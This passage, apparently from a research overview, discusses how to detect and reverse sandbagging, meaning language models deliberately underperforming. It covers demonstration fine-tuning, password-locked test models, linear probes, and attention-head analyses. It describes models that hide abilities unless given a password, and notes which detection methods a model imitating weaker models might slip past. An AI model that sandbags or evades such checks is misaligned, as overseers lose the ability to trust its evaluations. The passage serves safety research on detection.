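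The demonstration has to come from the kind of test the model is sandbagging on, because training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging did not restore their hidden abilities. This is a problem for tasks that people can't do themselves, because nobody can write a correct demonstration. The sandbagging models were also built to perform fully whenever the prompt contained a password, and this kind of sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals. Both sandbagging models in the main exercise came from Llama-3.3-70B, so the method may not work as well on other models.

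Another option is to measure a model's internal activity. In the auditing exercise, linear probes of this activity were more promising than tests of the outputs, but they flagged honest models that had unusual habits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, are organised differently when a model sandbags than when it answers honestly. A method like this doesn't depend on the model choosing the wrong questions to fail, so it could still work on a model that predicts weaker models well.
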